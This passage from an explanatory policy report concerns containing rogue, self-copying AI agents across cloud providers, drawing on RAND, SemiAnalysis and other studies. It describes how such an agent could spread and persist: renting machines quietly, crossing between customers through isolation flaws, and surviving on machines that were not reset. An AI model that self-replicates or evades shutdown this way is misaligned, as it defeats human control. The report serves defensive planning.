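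These laws mainly cover serious disruption or damage. An agent that pays for two machines and uses them quietly may cause neither, so the provider may have no duty to report it. A specific duty to report suspected self-copying agents would close this gap, but given the false-alarm arithmetic, it should probably apply only after a person has confirmed the suspicion.

### What RAND found about preparing for an emergency

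*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and AI companies also lacked a common way to analyse the risk. The report recommends regular exercises and better information sharing, including tracking computing resources. It warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

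Identifying the cause could take up much of the available time. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. According to RAND, about a week passed in the game before they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that they needed to know who or what was behind the attack to shape the international response.

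In a second study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three drastic options the United States could use alone, at short notice, against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. Vermeer found none of them reliable.

The most destructive option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, whose electromagnetic pulses can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers, but the power grid could suffer enormous damage. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

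Shutting down the internet would disrupt payments, public safety and industrial control systems, and probably wouldn't work completely. The United States could try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but most of them are probably based elsewhere. It has more influence over the root servers of the domain name system, since nine of their 12 operators are American. But other computers keep copies of the root servers' records, and an agent could use numerical addresses instead of names. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites.

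Even a successful internet shutdown would leave every copy of the AI in place. Responders would then have to organise the clean-up without the internet, which cloud providers' staff need to reach many of their own machines.

The last option is to release AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, but it is speculative, and the programs could themselves escape control.

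Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so the study is not evidence against isolating particular machines. Vermeer concludes that countries and companies should plan together before a crisis, because that would make quick local action possible.

### The weakest provider

A few slow providers can make a coordinated shutdown fail. As the earlier two-group calculation showed, the copies they host can keep a population going no matter how quickly other providers remove theirs.

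Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters at 25 AI cloud companies. Nanos and colleagues found several failures to keep customers apart:

- At one provider, a badly configured monitoring system exposed data about every other customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency.
- At another, software was more than two years out of date. The testers showed that one customer could run code on another's machines, using two accounts of their own.
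- On another provider's cluster, the testers could see 532 machine names and network connections, including other customers'.
- On several providers' systems, the testers' program escaped from its container, a lightweight form of isolation, although a virtual machine still separated it from the physical computer.

A rogue agent at such a provider might be able to spread from one customer to another without ordering a machine. Suspending the account where staff first found it would then miss some of the copies. Some providers also passed machines from one customer to the next without resetting them, so a copy might still be on a machine when the next customer started using it.

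Providers' responses to the test findings give some indication of how quickly they would remove a rogue workload, which the tests did not measure. Every provider confirmed a fix, or let the testers verify one, within the 90 days that SemiAnalysis allowed. Some were slow to reply or hostile, and SemiAnalysis had to tell their customers and investors about the problem. Ninety days is normal for fixing a software flaw but would be far too long for removing an agent.

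The sample may make the industry look better than it is, because these companies had given SemiAnalysis machines to test for a public ranking. In an earlier rating, SemiAnalysis counted more than 100 companies renting out AI chips. The problem isn't limited to small companies, since one of the environments tested at Microsoft Azure had an outdated chip driver.

Small providers may also lack the staff to respond. The research firm Omdia found that 43% of neoclouds were looking for network engineers and security specialists, according to BizTechReports' *Neoclouds not ready for AI networking* (2026).

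Nanos and colleagues say leading AI companies usually rent whole physical machines from neoclouds and give them read-only access. If a rogue agent got into one of these clusters, the neocloud might have to either wait for the customer to act or disconnect far more machines than necessary.

### Uncooperative countries and private machines

A foreign provider that ignores warnings still depends on other companies for its internet connection. In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a US hosting company that served several large botnets, and the world's spam fell by more than half almost overnight. Omdia found that one neocloud in five relies on a single company for its connection to the wider internet. That company could cut the neocloud off completely, but all of the neocloud's honest customers would lose their connection too.

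Governments can also sanction the provider, since it is legally a person or company even if the agent isn't. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company that had supplied a ransomware gang. Sanctions make it harder for a host to buy equipment and receive payments, but they don't switch off its machines.

Cooperation with rival countries is possible, since China helped block Conficker. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) examines how China could extend its AI rules to cover emergencies. A rogue agent that threatened Chinese and American companies would give both governments a reason to act, though each might first suspect the other of releasing it.

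Privately owned machines have no cloud provider to warn. An internet provider can disconnect a home with an infected machine or notify the owner, and courts have sometimes let police remove malware remotely. A company running an agent on its own servers decides whether to shut it down, until a court intervenes. Cloud providers can still help by refusing connections from known copies and sharing their addresses.

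### Drills, shared contacts and agreed triggers

The easiest improvement would be a list of people at each provider who can isolate a machine at any hour. Nvidia may already have a channel to many neoclouds, because it gives companies that join its programme advance notice of security flaws. Nvidia or the industry groups could use a similar list to warn providers about rogue agents.

A list is useful only if the people on it know what to do. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises in 2025 about a loss of control at an AI company and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do. An exercise for cloud providers could place a harmless test program at ten of them, send out a warning and measure how long each provider takes to isolate the program. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* recommends that companies also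 record what else stops working when they shut a system down.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes two kinds of response. For accidents, companies would prepare automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that pause trading when a stock market falls sharply. If an AI actively resists, governments would authorise increasingly severe measures, from isolating particular systems to denying it computing power across borders. The distinction is sensible, but providers may not know at first which kind of incident they have. They could start with an automatic measure that is easy to reverse, then escalate if copies reappear.

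Providers would still need to agree on what triggers a shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines warning levels that might help. Level 3, for example, means several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern. A more precise trigger for cloud providers might be two of them independently confirming the same unauthorised agent in unrelated accounts within 24 hours. Every participating provider would then search for the agent, isolate any match for 12 hours and freeze that account's quotas.

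### Misuse and mistakes

A standing power to shut down workloads everywhere would be dangerous if misused. A government could silence a news site by calling its servers a security threat, and a company could send a false warning about a competitor. Vague criteria for a shutdown would make such misuse easier. Bureau of AI notes that, in the available summaries, neither California's proposal nor the federal SAFE AI Act specifies what evidence would justify an emergency order.

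Honest mistakes would also spread further. Suppose 20 providers each send one mistaken warning a year. If all of them act automatically on every warning, each will act on 19 mistaken warnings a year from other providers. Requiring a second provider to independently confirm each warning from its own records would prevent most of these errors.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises business customers' concern about losing a service they depend on. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. To avoid repeating Railway's outage across many providers, a shared plan should isolate individual machines by default and require a human decision before anyone suspends a whole account.

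An expiry time would limit the harm further. If an isolation order lapsed after 12 hours unless a court or an independent reviewer renewed it, a shop isolated by mistake might lose only half a day's sales. By comparison, some suspended Google Cloud customers have waited a week or more for an appeal.
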